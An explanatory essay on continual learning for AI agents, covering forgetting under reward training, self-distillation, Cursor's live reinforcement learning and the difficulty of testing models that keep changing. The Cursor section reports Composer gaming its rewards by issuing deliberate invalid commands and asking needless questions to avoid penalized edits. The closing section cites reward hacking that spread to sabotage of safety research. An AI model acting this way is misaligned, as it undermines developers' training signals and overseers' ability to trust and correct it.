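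The publishing agent shows why reward training might lead to a smaller KL. Suppose it replaces an expired access token from the command line in 50% of attempts and through the registry's website in 10%, and fails in the other 40%. Reward strengthens both solutions. If it keeps their proportions, the agent ends up using the command line 83% of the time and the website 17%. Suppose a developer instead trains the agent on demonstrations by someone who always uses the website. The agent then learns to stop using the command line. Both agents now always succeed, but the imitator has moved much further from the starting policy. The KL with the old and new policies swapped in the formula is 0.51 for the reward-trained agent and 2.30 for the imitator. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that policy gradients lead to the always-successful policy closest to the starting one by this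 swapped measure.

The advantage seems to come from on-policy training, which means training the model on answers it already tends to give. Two experiments show that the reward itself is not the source. In the first, the researchers gave the small network correct labels chosen to keep the KL as low as possible, and supervised training caused even less forgetting than reward training. In the second, a model trained only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, did about as well as one trained with GRPO.

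### Harder tests in 2026

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the KL rule on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On one set of new knowledge, a larger KL was associated with more forgetting, as predicted. On another, a larger KL was often associated with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each comparison used only six training runs, so the second result casts doubt on the rule but doesn't refute it.

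Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a stronger challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They suspected that the tasks in earlier studies had already appeared in the models' pre-training, which would make the skills easier to keep. They therefore trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that processes images and text, on five recent data sets in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts.

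| Training method | Average score just after learning each task | Average score at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | −22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −10.9 |
| GSPO, a relative of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −14.1 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | −2.4 |

Reward training still caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, consistent with the comparison in *RL's Razor*, but it caused far too much for a model meant to keep learning from its work.

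GRPO often penalises a model for drifting from a reference model, but developers measure this drift on the current task, not on the earlier tasks where forgetting would show. Luo and colleagues' method finds the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and makes them harder to change again, without needing any old data. On a range of other tests, the model trained this way scored 64.3%, up from 59.5% for the original model, while the GRPO model fell to 53.1%.

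A theoretical paper, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), helps explain the pattern. It treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. The best fit to examples of only the new behaviour drops the old behaviour completely, but if 10% of the examples come from the old tasks, the best fit keeps 10% of the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old behaviour when the two are very different, but the proof assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, which an agent learning on the job lacks unless someone provides one.

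### Learning from a session without keeping it

Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, but much office work never gets a clear score. On-policy self-distillation can work without a reward. It trains a model to act as it would with a record of past events, even when it doesn't have that record.

On Tuesday, the publishing agent's upload fails because its access token has expired, and the developer keeps the record of that session, *c*. Later, the developer gives the model a similar task, *x*, without the record, and the model writes an answer, *y*. The same model then reads the record and the task, and goes through that answer one token at a time. At each point, it calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token now that it knows what happened on Tuesday. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar probabilities without the record, by minimizing

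L(θ) = E<sub>y∼π<sub>θ</sub></sub> [ Σ<sub>t</sub> KL( π<sub>θ</sub>(· | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) ‖ π(· | x, c, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) ) ]

Researchers call the model the teacher when it is given the record and the student when it is not. The update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the difference between the two by learning to ignore the record.

Suppose the student starts the task with a 90% chance of uploading at once and a 10% chance of checking the access token's expiry date first. The teacher, having read about Tuesday, has a 20% chance of uploading at once and an 80% chance of checking. With the step size of 0.1 from earlier examples, one update raises the student's chance of checking from 10% to 10.6%, and more updates move it towards 80%. The student can learn to check first even if it uploaded at once in its own answer, because the objective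 compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every option at that point.

A pass or fail reward could easily miss this lesson. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, and in each one it uploads immediately, gets the error, requests a new access token and succeeds. All eight rewards are 1, so every advantage is 0 and GRPO learns nothing. Self-distillation still learns to check first, because the record contains the error message, which changes what the teacher would do. Training the model to predict the whole transcript would also use the message, but it would teach every irrelevant detail of the session too.

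Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used the method with expert examples as the extra context. Without an example, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model picked the right software tool for 42% of requests. With a suitable example, it always picked correctly, so the model with an example could teach the model without one. The researchers then trained one model on three skills in turn. It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas a model trained with supervised fine-tuning quickly lost the earlier ones.

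They also taught the model about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its pre-training. Some test questions were directly about the articles, while others were indirect, such as which countries had needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions fully correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
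| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Lampinen and colleagues argued that a model trained on a text often can't use the text's facts to answer new kinds of question, and the first row fits that claim well. Self-distillation worked almost as well as having the article in the context. It used about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, and the trained model sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when it had been given no text.

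### When the teacher is wrong

Self-distillation can only pass on what the model has learned in context. If the agent wrongly concludes on Tuesday that the connection was faulty, the teacher will recommend reconnecting, and training will put that mistake into the weights. This is a serious risk because agents in Continual Learning Bench often reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite contrary feedback. The method also depends on how well the model learns from context. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did better by four and seven points, respectively.

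However, when Hübotter and colleagues kept updating the teacher along with the student, the student became more accurate than the original teacher. Byrnes's argument concerns a model that reads more and more while its weights stay fixed. A model that alternates between reading and updating its weights might get further, though nobody has shown one inventing a new subject this way.

Giving the teacher too much information can also make it a worse example for the student. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that information about one particular problem may not help a student that can't see it, and that this training can suppress a model's checking and correction of its own work. This is probably because a model that can see the right answer has little need to check its work.

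Error messages don't always help either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used self-distillation to train a model to write fast programs for graphics chips. With error messages and timings in the teacher's context, the model scored 26.3%, compared with 30.4% without them. Results varied a lot across the three runs, but the version with feedback did worse in each. The tasks already gave a detailed numerical score, so the text may have added little information.

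Researchers also disagree about how much models forget when trained with self-distillation. After Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on programming alone, its average score on other tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4%, compared with 41.8% for a model trained with GRPO. But in *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results when they used the same method to train models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn.

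After the first stage, self-distillation had raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, the mathematics score had dropped back to 34.4%, and the tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% for the original model. A version in which the teacher changed faster fell almost to zero after the third stage. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

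Wang and colleagues attribute this to the detail of the training signal, which covers every token and so reinforces formatting habits and small mistakes along with useful behaviour. A teacher that keeps changing with the student can pick up these mistakes and teach them again. They had some success with a teacher that stayed fixed for ten steps at a time and then caught up with the student. After training on mathematics, the average over five tests was 71.8% with this method, compared with 65.3% when the teacher changed at every step.

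These results are hard to reconcile with the three-skill experiment, in which the model lost little. The Berkeley study of notes and weight changes was also mixed: a model trained with self-distillation maintained its performance across three subjects but forgot many unchanged facts. Training on the model's own answers evidently isn't enough to prevent forgetting. The task order, the teacher and the settings all seem to matter, and a company updating a model on unpredictable work can't choose the order.

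### Updates from users at Cursor

Cursor already uses reinforcement learning to train its Tab model on what users do, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and it is trained on whether the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company gets a lot of feedback on one narrow task. Cursor reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

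*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor now does something similar with Composer, its coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates all the weights, tests the new version for major losses of ability, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps keep the training on-policy, because most of the data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update.

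In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they come from real work, unlike the results of most continual-learning experiments. They provide little evidence about forgetting over years. Cursor also replaces the underlying model from time to time. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Starting over from a base model in this way would remove any loss of plasticity along with the old weights.

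Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. At first, Cursor discarded attempts in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at the task. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. This is true of tricks that annoy users, but a trick that pleases them, such as flattery, would look like an improvement.

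All of Cursor's users still get the same updates, but Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organizations. Those versions would have far less data to learn from, which could be a problem because the training signal is noisy and Cursor needs large batches to see progress.

### Faster ways to change the weights

Researchers have built prototypes that change weights much faster than ordinary training does. Doc-to-LoRA, introduced by Sakana AI in 2026, uses a second network that reads a document and immediately produces a low-rank adapter for the main model. The main model can then answer questions about the document without having it in context. Training the second network is slow, but it happens only once, in advance.

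In end-to-end test-time training, a model reads a long text in chunks and updates some of its weights after each chunk to predict the text better. Developers prepare the model with an outer training loop, as in meta-reinforcement learning, so that a few quick updates improve its predictions. The model's memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, as an ordinary transformer's cache does. Both prototypes show that a network can quickly store text in its weights, but neither shows that an agent can gather months of lessons this way and keep its older abilities.

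Hübotter and colleagues have also trained a model on a single hard programming problem while the model was trying to solve it, as AlphaProof does with proofs. Their method found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

"Dreaming" is still only a proposal. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel imagines a model that builds a simulation of a user's work and practises in it, changing its weights as it goes. His precedent is EfficientZero, which learns a new Atari game from two hours of play and would probably beat a human novice with the same practice. It plays dozens of simulated steps for every real one. Patel calls dreaming much more speculative than self-distillation, because the whole world is much harder to simulate than the game of Go. If the model misunderstood the user's work, its simulation would also be wrong, and it would practise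 the wrong tasks.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Companies normally run their safety tests after the last change to a model's weights. If the weights continue to change after release, the results apply to an earlier version of the model. Even training unrelated to safety can affect it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained chat models further on school mathematics, and their scores for safety and helpfulness fell as their behaviour drifted from the original, though larger models' scores fell less. Live training like Cursor's gives a model new chances to learn to cheat, and in Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research.

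A company can test every update, as Cursor does, but a five-hour cycle leaves no time for weeks of probing by outside experts. Learning separately for each customer would make testing much harder, because a company with 10,000 customers and weekly updates would produce 520,000 versions of its model in a year.

Changes to weights are also harder to inspect than notes. An engineer who reads "Check the token's expiry date before uploading" can see what the agent has learned, and can delete the line if it is wrong. The same lesson in the weights is a small change to a huge number of values, mixed with everything else the model has learned. Keeping each customer's lessons in a separate adapter would at least let the company remove them all at once, but it still couldn't easily read what they were.

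Companies will therefore have to rely more on watching what a model does after release. This is how Cursor discovered that Composer was asking too many questions, when the share of responses with edits began to fall. Edits are easy to count, but a growing tendency to mislead users would be much harder to measure.
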